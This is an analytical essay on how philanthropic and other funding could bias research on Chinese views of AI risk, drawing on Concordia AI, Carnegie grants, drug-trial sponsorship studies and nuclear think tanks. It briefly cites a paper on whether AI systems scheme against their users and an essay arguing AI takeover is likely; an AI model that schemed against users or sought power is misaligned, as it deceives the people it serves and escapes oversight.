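### Concordia AI's income

Concordia AI has no known public list of funders or statement of income. It works with government bodies, AI companies and foreign research institutes, and could be receiving money from any of them. Its founder, Brian Tse, called it an "independent social enterprise" in *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with The Cognitive Revolution. A social enterprise is usually a business with a social purpose, but many also accept donations. Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse* calls Concordia a "startup", which doesn't identify its funders either.

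When the interviewer asked what Concordia does, Tse described three kinds of work. Its staff sit on national standards committees and advise government bodies. They help AI companies write and implement safety frameworks. They also organise international forums and explain Chinese developments to foreigners. He did not say in his answer which of these activities earn money.

Neither Tse's answer nor the short profiles of him give Concordia's annual income, how much of it comes from fees, donations and public funds, who the largest payers are, or what rights they have over publication. A reader would need this information to judge Concordia's financial independence. Concordia may have ordinary reasons for discretion, since naming a foreign donor could attract police attention in Beijing and naming a government client could make Washington trust it less. Its silence is therefore weak evidence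 of anything improper.

The work with AI companies carries the clearest potential conflict of interest. Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab, which builds models, wrote a framework for managing AI risk together. Concordia also runs a platform that tests leading models, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* describes as an effort to evaluate safety independently. If a developer paid Concordia for advice while Concordia tested its model, Concordia would have the same conflict as a credit-rating agency that grades its clients' bonds. No evidence has emerged that this has happened, and Concordia and the lab could have written the framework without either paying the other.

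Western partners could also support Concordia without giving it a grant, for example by paying for a venue or a researcher's time on a joint project. Concordia would then not appear on any donor's list of grantees. In February 2025 it held a seminar in Paris with the Carnegie Endowment, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and two centres at Tsinghua, and it published a report with Carnegie and the Oxford initiative. It is unclear who paid for the seminar.

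### What each payer would mean for independence

An independent Chinese group's realistic sources of money are the state, clients and foreign donors. A group that depends on state contracts can probably criticise a company's model more safely than it can report that a ministry is ignoring a danger. Foreign readers would have good reason to trust such a group's summary of an official standard, but less reason to trust its opinion of how seriously officials take it.

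Client fees could tempt a group to choose easy tests, leave out embarrassing results, or make Beijing's rules sound demanding, since strict rules bring in customers. A group funded by a safety-oriented philanthropy abroad might exaggerate the prospects for cooperation that its donor hopes to see. Foreign money could also make Chinese officials less willing to talk to the group, and the police could cut off the money.

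Agreement among groups with different funders is weaker evidence when those funders want similar conclusions. The Chinese government wants to look responsible abroad, compliance firms benefit if regulation looks serious, and foreign donors hope for a willing partner. All of them could welcome a report that China takes AI risk seriously, whether it came from a state institute, a testing firm or a foreign-funded group.

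Findings that a likely payer would dislike are more informative about a group's independence. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that its risk measures had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A developer among its clients is unlikely to have welcomed that result, so it is some evidence that commercial pressure does not control what Concordia publishes. It is less useful for judging the influence of a safety-oriented donor, who would expect risks to rise.

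## How a funder can affect what a study concludes

A funder influences a study most when it chooses the question and the researcher, before any writing begins. Afterwards, it may comment on drafts, and the researcher may write with the next grant in mind. Open Philanthropy's 2025 grant to Matt Sheehan's project at Carnegie is a useful example because the grant and the call for proposals it probably came from are both public. No public evidence suggests that the funder altered Sheehan's findings, but the documents show where it could have influenced them.

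### The question

Good Ventures does not name the request for proposals that led to the grant. The most likely candidate is one that Open Philanthropy (2024) had announced by July 2024 and closed in January 2026, after it became Coefficient Giving.

Of the six subjects listed in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, the closest to Sheehan's work is international AI governance, which includes "working to improve coordination and cooperation among key state actors". An applicant under that heading would naturally ask how the United States and China could cooperate, and might spend less time on whether they can.

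Coefficient Giving also excluded work without major relevance to catastrophic risk. A scholar who wanted to study how Beijing uses AI rules to protect jobs would probably have needed another funder. If the main funders all exclude such work, readers will find many reports on Chinese views of catastrophe and few on Chinese officials' other concerns. Even if every report is accurate, readers may then conclude that catastrophe is one of the officials' main concerns.

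Staff judged each application partly on its "theory of change", a plausible account of how the project would reduce catastrophic risk. This is obvious for a project to help Chinese and American regulators understand each other, but a project likely to find that Chinese officials are indifferent needs a longer argument, for instance that it would stop donors from wasting money on dialogue.

The call did leave room for discouraging answers. Coefficient Giving said a project could argue that a policy was unfeasible or unwise, and it suggested asking whether the plausible results would matter for policy. A finding of Chinese indifference would clearly matter for policy. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, an earlier copy of the call, also listed *Secure, Governable Chips* and a study of national competitiveness in semiconductors as examples of fundable work. Both are probably more useful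 to officials who design export controls than to people who organise dialogues.

The research question can change again before the funder approves the grant. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, internal discussion occasionally leads to substantial revisions, such as a narrower focus. Suppose a team proposes to interview 30 Chinese officials, and the funder, to save money, suggests keeping only the ten who work on AI safety. Those ten are likely to be the most worried about it, so the study would probably overstate how worried the officials are as a group, even if the funder wanted no particular answer. Sheehan's proposal is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it changed.

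### The researchers

Coefficient Giving told applicants that familiarity with the perspective behind its AI grants would probably improve their chances, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree with most of its staff. Open Philanthropy's suggested readings included *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and an essay arguing that, without countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI probably ends in an AI takeover. Applicants who rejected this argument could still apply, but a specialist in Chinese bureaucracy who had never come across it would start at a disadvantage.

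The funder also preferred project leaders with a record of good research who worked with an established institution. Sheehan met both conditions and had already received one grant. These preferences are sensible ways to find competent people, but they also favour those already in the field.

Comparing rejected proposals with successful ones would be the most direct way to find out whether Open Philanthropy favoured hopeful researchers, but no public list of the rejected ones is known. Most rejected applicants received no feedback. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy raised the standard for new applications because it had received more than its staff could handle.

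Open calls are unusual for Coefficient Giving, whose staff find most grantees themselves. When it closed this one, it said it would put more staff time into identifying gaps and less into the call. Whom the staff know therefore matters more. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that the staff who investigate grants are "often closely tied" to the funders and grantees in their areas. They must declare close friends, partners and former employers, and the organisation may bring in an independent reviewer or remove them from the decision. These rules guard against favours to friends, but they would not stop an honest investigator from finding people with similar views more convincing.

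One investigator's opinion can also affect several sources of money. Applicants could let Open Philanthropy show their proposals to more than 20 other donors. Those donors together declined most of what it recommended in 2024, so they made their own decisions. But they were unlikely to hear from Open Philanthropy about a proposal its staff had disliked.

### Project money and general support

Carnegie's grant is for a named project. Coefficient Giving tells recipients in its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* to raise significant changes in their activities with their programme officer. They must return any restricted money left at the end of the grant or ask for an extension.

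A team might discover halfway through a project that the officials it planned to interview have little say over AI policy. It would need the funder's agreement to spend the remaining money studying a different ministry. The funder might well agree, but the team would have to persuade the people who had approved the original question.

General support leaves such decisions to the recipient. In 2023 the Packard Foundation awarded Carnegie $1,125,000 over three years, partly as general support for the institution and partly as core support for three of its programmes. Carnegie could spend that grant much more freely than the $200,000 Packard gave it in 2025 for research on the benefits and risks of AI for democracy.

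A funder that gives general support has less control over any particular study, but its choice of recipient matters more. Coefficient Giving sets a higher standard for general support than for project grants and expects the recipient's plans to closely match its earlier successful work, so the recipient has already shown the funder what kind of work to expect. The recipient may also have more to lose if the funding ends, since general support often pays for salaries and rent that project grants would not cover.

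### Drafts and publication

Neither Coefficient Giving's account of its process nor its answers to grantees mention a right to review research drafts. This is some evidence that it does not ask for one, though only the grant agreement could settle this.

Coefficient Giving's staff commonly check in with researchers every six months during a project to discuss progress, difficulties and any questions left over from the approval stage. A researcher who describes a preliminary finding during a check-in may learn from the follow-up questions what result the listener hoped for.

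Sometimes the funder is the intended reader. Open Philanthropy paid Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, $612,185 under a contract for AI governance work that the funder thought might inform its grantmaking. Such a client has more opportunity to steer the research, but it also needs accurate answers.

A team can also bias its results by choosing what to publish. Suppose it writes four memos. Two report that Chinese officials are worried about losing control of AI, and two report that they are uninterested. The team turns the first two into public reports and keeps the others for private briefings, because it expects to need the same officials' help next year. Each public report is accurate, but a reader who sees only them will be misled about the officials' views, and the funder may never learn that the other two memos exist.

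### The hope of renewal

Open Philanthropy wrote that what it learned from check-in calls played "a central part" in its decisions on whether to renew grants and for how much. A researcher therefore has good reason to make those calls go well.

Sheehan's project received about $299,000 a year under its first grant and $222,000 a year under its second, a drop of about a quarter. This shows that renewal can affect how much money a project receives as well as whether it is funded. The drop does not necessarily mean that the funder was disappointed, since the project's scope or Carnegie's other income may have changed.

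How a funder measures success can also affect what a study concludes. Nobody can observe a catastrophe that a project prevented, so funders have to use indirect measures. For a dialogue, these might be the seniority of the Chinese participants, whether they came back, or whether both sides signed a statement. An organiser who reported that the Chinese participants had no influence in Beijing would give the funder valuable information, but would also describe a failure by those measures.

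When Coefficient Giving's animal welfare fund declines to renew a grant, it often softens the loss by paying for one more year, according to the funder's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*. It is unclear whether Coefficient Giving's AI programme does the same.

Fear of losing funding can affect a study even if the fear is groundless. The head of an institute may wrongly believe that a funder dislikes criticism and tell a junior colleague to tone down a report. The funder could truthfully say that it never asked for a change, but the report would still be milder.

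### Donors and grantees as one community

In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Holden Karnofsky cited philanthropy's "particular power dynamics" as one reason for leaving Open Philanthropy. These dynamics may be stronger where donors and grantees belong to the same small community.

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the organisations that work on extreme AI risk to a few overlapping movements, including effective altruism, and attribute their rise partly to close relationships with major donors. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had granted $330 million in the area. It funded fellowships, conferences, academic research and new organisations, which gave it many ways to express its strategic preferences. Campos and Schiff also repeat other scholars' criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture".

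Spending on training may have the most lasting effect. Open Philanthropy's call listed fellowships at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy as examples of the training it could support. A funder that pays for a young researcher's fellowship and later her first job helps create the group from which it will choose future grantees. She may never have had to please anyone, and may have entered the field because she already shared the funder's worries.

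Campos and Schiff's chapter is good evidence that donors and grantees are close, but it does not test whether this closeness changes anyone's findings. It is a narrative history built from published sources, including scholarship, news articles and blog posts. Campos and Schiff did not conduct interviews or compare funded researchers with unfunded ones, and they call for interviews and historical research to fill the gaps. Their warning that "the potential for conflicts of interest is real" is about the community's ties to AI companies, and they hardly discuss China.

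It also contains evidence that members of the community do not all think alike. They disagree about whether to pause AI development and whether companies such as Anthropic do more good than harm. They have also argued about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which some defended on the grounds that it may have given Open Philanthropy more say in how OpenAI approached safety. Influence was thus part of the case for the grant, though OpenAI, which was building AI systems, was in a quite different position from a think tank studying China.

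### Pressure and selection

A funder can affect a study's conclusions through pressure or selection. Pressure changes what researchers write, for example when they fear losing a grant, even if the funder never mentions it. A selection effect occurs when a funder chooses researchers who already expect China to cooperate. They can write exactly what they believe, and the literature will still be skewed toward their view.

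A promise of editorial independence can reduce pressure but does not affect selection. If pressure were at work, the same researcher would become more hopeful after receiving a grant. Selection would leave her views unchanged but make hopeful researchers more likely to have jobs in the field. Comparing funded studies with unfunded ones, as researchers have done in other fields, can show that their conclusions differ, but not whether pressure or selection caused the difference.

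Safety-oriented philanthropies do not obviously select in favour of engagement with China. In 2022 Open Philanthropy awarded $5,149,398 over three years to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington national security think tank (Good Ventures, *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*, 2022). This was almost five times the combined value of the two grants to Sheehan's project, although it covered AI policy in general. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that the funder supported the centre and RAND to study AI security, including ways to enforce rules through the chips themselves. Grantees who study chip controls and those who study dialogue have different policies in mind, but probably most of them share a concern about catastrophic risk.

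Funding both chip specialists and people who favour dialogue does not guarantee balance on each question. If the specialists write about chips and leave Chinese officials' attitudes to the people who favour dialogue, the literature on those attitudes could still be one-sided.

Coefficient Giving says that it and Good Ventures provide a large share of AI safety funding, and that other donors can correct its blind spots. It also says that some conservative groups that could do helpful work on AI policy may not suit Good Ventures. This is compatible with its call for proposals, which welcomed applicants from across the political spectrum, because its staff can recommend a conservative group to another donor. The effect on China research is uncertain, since distrust of Beijing is common in both American parties.

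### Illustration: one report from a selected field

A simple calculation shows how much selection could matter. The numbers are invented. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the Chinese government is serious about AI risk, and then sees a report concluding that it is. Such a report appears with probability 0.8 if China is serious and 0.3 if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the reader's new probability is:

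(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 73 per cent

Now suppose selection raises the second probability from 0.3 to 0.6, so that hopeful reports often appear even when China is not serious:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 57 per cent

The report is still evidence, but it should raise the reader's confidence by 7 points instead of 23. A reader who does not know about the selection will go to 73 per cent, which is about 16 points too high.

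By choosing which analysts to fund, a funder could change what studies conclude without any analyst changing her mind. Suppose that when China is serious, hopeful and sceptical analysts both recognise it 80 per cent of the time. When China is not serious, hopeful analysts wrongly report that it is serious 70 per cent of the time, and sceptical analysts do so 20 per cent of the time. If a fifth of the analysts are hopeful, the overall rate of false reports is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.3. If funders choose analysts so that four-fifths are hopeful, the rate doubles to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6.

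In this example, a discouraging report from the selected field is less convincing than one from the original field, even though it goes against the selected field's tilt. It would lower the reader's probability that China is serious from 50 to 33 per cent, whereas one from the original field would lower it to 22 per cent. This is because the selected field has fewer analysts who are good at noticing when China is not serious, but its analysts miss real seriousness as often as those in the original field. If hopeful analysts rarely missed real seriousness, a discouraging report from the selected field would carry more weight.

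### Shared goals

A researcher who wants a dialogue to succeed has a reason to read ambiguous Chinese statements hopefully, whoever pays her. For example, Chinese officials often call for AI that is safe and controllable, but the usual Chinese word for "safe", *anquan*, also means "secure". An official who uses it may be worried that AI could escape human control, or that chatbots will criticise the Communist Party. If the rest of the speech does not make clear which he means, the researcher may settle on the meaning she hopes he intended.

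Something similar may happen in technical research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes a paper on whether AI systems scheme against their users. The paper warns that researchers who are worried about AI may be "naturally prone to over-interpret in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours", and adds that many of the relevant papers come from a small, close-knit group. Their shared fear would make them too ready to see danger, much as people who organise dialogues would be too ready to see goodwill. The passage gives only modest support to this comparison because it describes a risk of bias without measuring its size.

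The usual reply is that every analyst has goals, so disqualifying people for having them would leave nobody to write about China. An analyst at a think tank that favours export controls has a reason to read the same speech as propaganda, and consultants have commercial motives.

The reply is correct about individuals, and it rules out dismissing a report merely because its author hopes for cooperation. It works less well for a whole literature, where different goals can cancel each other out only if people with different goals get to write. Suppose half of all analysts overestimate Chinese concern by 10 percentage points and half underestimate it by the same amount. The average of all their estimates is right, but if nine out of ten funded analysts come from the first half, the average of the funded estimates is 8 points too high.

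Goals also differ in how much they depend on what a study finds. Someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe can accept a finding that Beijing is indifferent and work on American regulation instead, but someone whose job is to run a US–China dialogue has fewer alternatives. She also needs her Chinese hosts to invite her back, which gives her a reason to be tactful that is unrelated to the funder.

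To test whether analysts' goals affect their conclusions, researchers could give analysts with different goals the same translated statements, with the speakers' names and countries removed, and ask how much concern about AI each statement expresses. Shared goals would be less of a worry if hopeful and sceptical analysts gave similar answers. Consistent disagreement would provide an estimate of how much goals matter. No such test of engagement research is known.

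### Illustration: six correlated reports

A formula shows how much less reports count for when they share sources of error. If *n* studies are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth this many independent studies:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The formula gives the number of independent studies whose average would have the same variance as the average of *n* correlated studies. Independent errors partly cancel, so the variance of the average of *n* independent studies is a single study's variance divided by *n*. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ.

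Suppose six reports agree and ρ is 0.6, again an invented figure. Together they are worth 6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.6) = 1.5 independent reports. A seventh report of the same kind would raise the value only to 1.52, and even a hundred in total would be worth only 1.66. But adding one report of equal quality whose errors were unrelated to those of the first six would raise the value from 1.5 to 2.5, if the reader gave it enough weight.

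Adding donors would not necessarily lower ρ by much, because researchers with different funders may still rely on the same documents and officials. The formula also does not correct for a bias that every study shares. If all six reports overestimate Chinese concern by 10 points because of how funders chose their authors, their average will also be 10 points too high. Nobody has measured ρ for engagement research, and the result depends heavily on its value. If ρ were 0.2, the same six reports would provide as much information as three independent ones.

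## Evidence of funder influence in other fields

The best evidence of a funding effect, a measured association between who pays for research and its conclusions, comes from medicine. Clinical trials usually name their sponsors, and many test the same treatments, so researchers can compare trials funded by a manufacturer with trials that were not. Policy research rarely allows such a clean comparison. Studies of think tanks rely mostly on donor lists and interviews, so their evidence is weaker, but think tank work is much more like engagement research than clinical trials are.

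### Drug trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. It was a review for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies were favourable on each measure, about 64 per cent of sponsored studies would report favourable results and 67 per cent favourable conclusions.

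Poor methods do not seem to explain the gap. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well they assigned patients to treatments or followed them up, and sponsored studies were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. But the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with their own results. Comparing a study's evidence with its conclusions might therefore reveal bias that checking its methods may miss. Readers of engagement research can make this comparison by checking whether the Chinese statements quoted in a report support its main finding.

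The 75 papers did not establish whether sponsorship caused the difference, since companies might test better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this problem by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. Wyeth, for example, paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the trials, drugs appeared 49 per cent more effective when their manufacturer or marketer was involved.

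Most of this effect arose because trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well. The effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Think tanks do not normally register their interviews in advance, so if one published only its encouraging memos on China, outsiders could not easily find the rest.

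Oostrom found a larger sponsorship effect when she compared companies with one another than when she compared them with academic or government sponsors, probably because rival companies want opposite results. A similar study of China research would compare grantees of philanthropies that hope for cooperation with grantees of funders who benefit from rivalry. A large gap between the two groups would show that conclusions correlate with funding, but not which group was closer to the truth.

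### Guidelines, opinion pieces and economic models

Engagement research depends more on judgement than a drug trial does, which makes it closer to the medical documents that Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) examined in *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*. They asked whether authors with financial ties to a company recommended its products more often. The table compares their findings with those of Lundh and colleagues. A risk ratio above 1 means that sponsorship or financial ties were associated with more favourable findings, and an interval that includes 1 means chance could account for the difference.

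| Type of document | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drug and device studies: favourable results | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
| Drug and device studies: favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Clinical guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93–1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 1.20 | 0.99–1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 2.62 | 0.91–7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 1.20 | 0.97–1.49 |
| Guidelines, committee reports, opinion pieces and reviews combined | 1.26 | 1.09–1.44 |

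Opinion pieces are the most like think-tank reports and have the highest ratio, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that money influences them more. Nejstgaard and colleagues also warn that 15 of their 21 studies compared documents that may have differed in other ways, such as the drugs they discussed.

Economic models leave room for judgement too, because modellers must choose many assumptions. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* covers 89 evaluations of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, are worth their cost. All 54 industry-sponsored evaluations were favourable, compared with 22 of the 35 others. The difference came mainly from evaluations of statins for people who did not yet have heart disease, where all 24 sponsored evaluations were favourable but only 8 of the 19 others were. For patients who already had it, nearly all evaluations were favourable,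 whoever paid for them. Sponsorship may therefore matter most where the answer is in doubt. If so, research on how much Chinese officials worry about losing control of AI is more open to funder influence than research on the text of published Chinese regulations, which leaves much less room for interpretation.

### Financial interest and belief

A drug company can profit from a favourable finding even if it is false, at least until regulators or rivals expose the error, whereas a philanthropy that wants to prevent an AI catastrophe does not. The medical figures therefore cannot be used to estimate how much safety-oriented philanthropies affect research on China.

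Studies of funding bias in medicine may not measure the influence of philanthropies. *Recommendations for a uniform assessment of publication bias related to funding source* proposes classing foundation-funded trials as "non-industry", along with those funded by governments and universities. Researchers using that scheme would compare industry-funded trials with a group that includes foundation-funded ones, so the comparison would not reveal whether a foundation's beliefs had influenced its trials.

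Studies without company funding can also exaggerate benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found this difference in animal experiments, possibly because a company deciding whether to pay for human trials wants to know early if a drug will fail, while an academic scientist benefits from a striking result. A philanthropy deciding whether to support its first US–China dialogue similarly needs accurate advice. After it has supported dialogues for ten years and told other donors that they work, it is more like a company with a drug already on sale, which benefits from favorable findings.

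Studies in which nobody's income depends on the answer would give better evidence on the effect of belief. Nejstgaard and colleagues found only one study of non-financial interests. In that study, guidelines with a radiologist among the authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening, but the sample was only 12 guidelines and the difference could be due to chance. Radiologists may also earn money from screening, so the study does not separate the effect of belief from that of income.

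*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two experiments in which a study's conclusion affected how researchers judged it. In one, psychologists rated a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. Half read that the activists had higher well-being than other students, and half read the opposite. Left-leaning psychologists gave the first version higher ratings, although the manuscripts were otherwise identical. In the other, Norwegian researchers thought more highly of a study's design when its conclusion supported left-liberal views. Foundation staff may also judge finished research partly by its conclusion when they decide whether to renew a grant.

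Borjas and Breznau analysed an earlier experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to estimate whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The researchers had stated their views on immigration policy beforehand. Borjas and Breznau found that teams in favour of immigration tended to report more positive effects on support for welfare, and teams against it more negative ones, because they chose different statistical models. However, the gap was small in the raw averages and became large only after adjustment for the researchers' academic disciplines and other characteristics. Few teams opposed immigration.

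Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) dispute this result in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They argue that a coding error left out 80 results from four teams that did not fit the pattern, and that the association is no longer statistically significant once those results are restored. In *A lack of robustness in robustness checking*, Borjas and Breznau deny that there was an error. An association that depends on how researchers code four teams is weak evidence that belief alone changes findings. The experiments on reviewers are stronger evidence because they assigned the conclusions at random, but they tested how people judge research, not how they conduct it.

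### Nuclear weapons analysts

Research on nuclear weapons policy resembles engagement research. In both, a small group of experts writes for governments about catastrophic risk, few foundations pay for the work, and nobody can run an experiment to find out who is right. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas studied the funding of nuclear policy research in *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022) by examining the donors of 45 leading foreign policy think tanks and interviewing 13 people in 2020 and 2021. Nine were current or former think-tank staff. The other four had managed grants for a foundation, a defence contractor and two governments that rely on nuclear deterrence.

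Egeland and Pelopidas report that all 45 think tanks took money from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapons systems or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. However, their percentages imply a total of 42, since 58 per cent took company money, 91 per cent took government money and 56 per cent took both. Some of the remaining three may be state institutes that do not list their government as a donor. A donation from Boeing to a large think tank does not show that Boeing paid for the think tank's nuclear research, and some of the donations were very small.

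The interviews are more informative about how money affects research. Seven or eight of the nine analysts said they had censored themselves. When asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers would dislike it, one answered "all the time". Direct interference was rarer. One researcher resigned after their director cancelled a project under pressure from its main funder. Another interviewee had worked for a think tank that closed when a government withdrew its money, and believed the government did so because the staff had questioned nuclear deterrence.

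Some of the grant managers confirmed that they used money in this way. The contractor's manager hoped that recipients would think twice before contradicting the company's interests. A former foreign ministry official said that disloyal recipients knew they might not get another grant. These statements are especially credible because the speakers had little to gain by making them.

Egeland and Pelopidas nevertheless concluded that donors influence research mostly by choosing whom to fund and what to ask, more than by applying pressure. One interviewee said, "If you can control which questions are asked, you also control the discourse". Analysts who support deterrence may believe everything they write, but those who reject it have more trouble finding a job. This part of the study probably applies best to engagement research, because donors can have this influence without a financial stake.

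The analysts disagreed about whether several donors were better than one. One analyst thought having several donors gave researchers more freedom, while another said having to satisfy them all reduced arguments to a bland consensus. A third felt fairly secure because the main funder could not easily withdraw its money. A long grant that is hard to cancel might therefore protect researchers at a group like the Safe AI Forum better than several short ones.

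Thirteen interviews cannot show how common self-censorship is. Egeland and Pelopidas did not intend the sample to be representative, and they found some interviewees through others, so people with complaints may have led them to people with similar complaints. They also did not compare the analysts' publications with those of people who had different funding. Analysts at universities without such donors may also avoid unpopular topics because they worry about promotion or access to officials. Egeland and Pelopidas say the evidence makes funder influence plausible but does not prove it.

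*Nuclear weapons stakeholders threaten independent analysis* discloses that Pelopidas founded a research programme in Paris that refuses money from parties with a stake in nuclear policy. The European Research Council, a public body, paid for the study. Egeland and Pelopidas have a professional reason to think their way of working is better, although this does not make the interviews less informative.

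Foundations that want to reduce nuclear danger are the closest counterpart to a safety-oriented philanthropy, but Egeland and Pelopidas left funders who want to abolish nuclear weapons or disrupt the nuclear order to future research. The MacArthur Foundation, one of only two large foundations in the field, announced in 2021 that it would stop funding nuclear policy work because it saw too little impact. Egeland and Pelopidas expected its exit to give arms companies and governments more influence. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding research on China, its grantees might likewise have to turn to AI companies or governments, whose interests could be harder to reconcile with independent research.

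### Think tanks and the arms industry

Other work on think tanks gives more detail about funding than about its effects. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America*, a summary of a panel discussion, gives totals from the institute's database of donations to leading American foreign policy think tanks: $1.5 billion from the US government, $110 million from foreign governments and $35 million from Pentagon contractors. More than a third of the think tanks disclose nothing about their donors, so the true totals are probably higher. None of the three categories covers private foundations.

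In a brief accompanying the database, the Quincy Institute (2025) argues that such funding leads to censorship, a narrower range of views and, in rare cases, donors paying for particular research. The institute favours a more restrained American military policy, so it has a reason to look for faults in think tanks that take money from arms companies.

*Defense contractor funded think tanks dominate Ukraine debate* (Freeman, 2023), a Quincy brief, found a clear correlation between arms industry funding and think tanks' recommendations, but did not try to establish that one caused the other. Contractors may have chosen to fund think tanks that already favoured sending weapons to Ukraine.

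### The Institute of Pacific Relations

Rockefeller and Carnegie money once supported a large part of American research on China. The Institute of Pacific Relations, founded in 1925, brought together scholars and business people from countries around the Pacific. Businesses and philanthropies largely funded it, especially the Rockefeller Foundation, with support from the Carnegie Corporation as well. During the Second World War, officials attended its conferences in a nominally private capacity, much as they might attend a track 2 dialogue today.

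The institute also sponsored or published hundreds of books, including most of the important scholarship on China, Japan and South-East Asia. Its staff therefore had considerable influence over which research on Asia went ahead, much of it owed to a few donors. Its publications still expressed a range of views. Edward Carter, its secretary general, defended Stalin's purges, but the institute published both favourable and critical accounts of Soviet policy.

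Alfred Kohlberg, a member who had owned a textile business in China, accused the institute of communist sympathies in the 1940s. The charge attracted more attention after the communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, and critics said the institute had helped to "lose China". The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, under Senator Pat McCarran, investigated the institute in 1951 and 1952, reviewing some 20,000 documents and questioning staff. In its final report, the subcommittee said Soviet officials and American communists had regarded the institute as an instrument of communist policy, propaganda and military intelligence. It also accused communists of using the institute to turn American policy in Asia toward their own aims.

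About ten people associated with the institute did turn out to have been communists, but historians have not generally accepted that the institute was responsible for the communist victory in China. The subcommittee treated associations as evidence of influence. It was suspicious, for example, because Marxists had written for the institute's journal and communists had attended a conference in 1942. Those facts might justify a closer look at the research, but they do not show that it was biased, let alone that it changed the outcome of the civil war.

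The accusations still did harm. Owen Lattimore, a China specialist who had edited the journal, faced perjury charges over his testimony to the subcommittee until prosecutors dropped the case in 1955. The same year, the US tax authorities withdrew the institute's tax exemption, alleging that it had spread partisan propaganda and tried to influence the government. The institute fought the decision until a court rejected all the allegations in 1959, and it closed the next year.

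The funders also came under suspicion, and in 1952 the House of Representatives set up a committee to investigate whether tax-exempt foundations were supporting communism. Foundations that paid for controversial work on China now risked a congressional inquiry, and young scholars could see from Lattimore's case how such work might harm them. Both had reason to choose safer subjects, though it is hard to measure how many did.

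The institute might have declined even without the investigation. By the mid-1950s, the large foundations were moving their money to new centres for Asian studies at Harvard, Columbia and other universities, and some of the institute's contributors had joined the new Association for Asian Studies. China scholarship continued at these centres, in more institutions than before but still with support from large foundations. The institute's journal, *Pacific Affairs*, moved with its editor to the University of British Columbia, which still publishes it.

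## Whether funded research on China leans toward engagement

Engagement researchers with safety-oriented funding often favour dialogue with China, but their reports of Chinese views are often discouraging. Their central finding is that official Chinese documents now list loss of human control over AI as a risk. The documents support this, and analysts funded from other sources accept it. It is harder to establish how much such documents affect what Chinese officials and companies do.

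Anyone who reads Chinese can check a claim that a Chinese standards committee issued a warning. A recommendation that Washington hold talks about the warning depends on the author's goals as well as the facts. If sharing a funder's goal affects the research, the effect should show more in the recommendations and the choice of which facts to report than in the factual claims.

### Nine examples

Matt Sheehan's work at Carnegie has the clearest link to a grant. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) analysed Framework 2.0, the second version of an AI risk guide, which the standards committee TC260 had released a month earlier. The article has no funding statement, but it came out six months into Open Philanthropy's second grant to Sheehan's project. Sheehan and Singer found that the new version discussed catastrophic risk in more depth than the first,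 but judged that China still gave more weight to development "in both rhetoric and practice". They recommended no American policy. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) had likewise found that safety was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition.

Another Carnegie paper, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), covers CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The paper calls its emergence a pivotal moment but says CnAISDA faces substantial domestic challenges.

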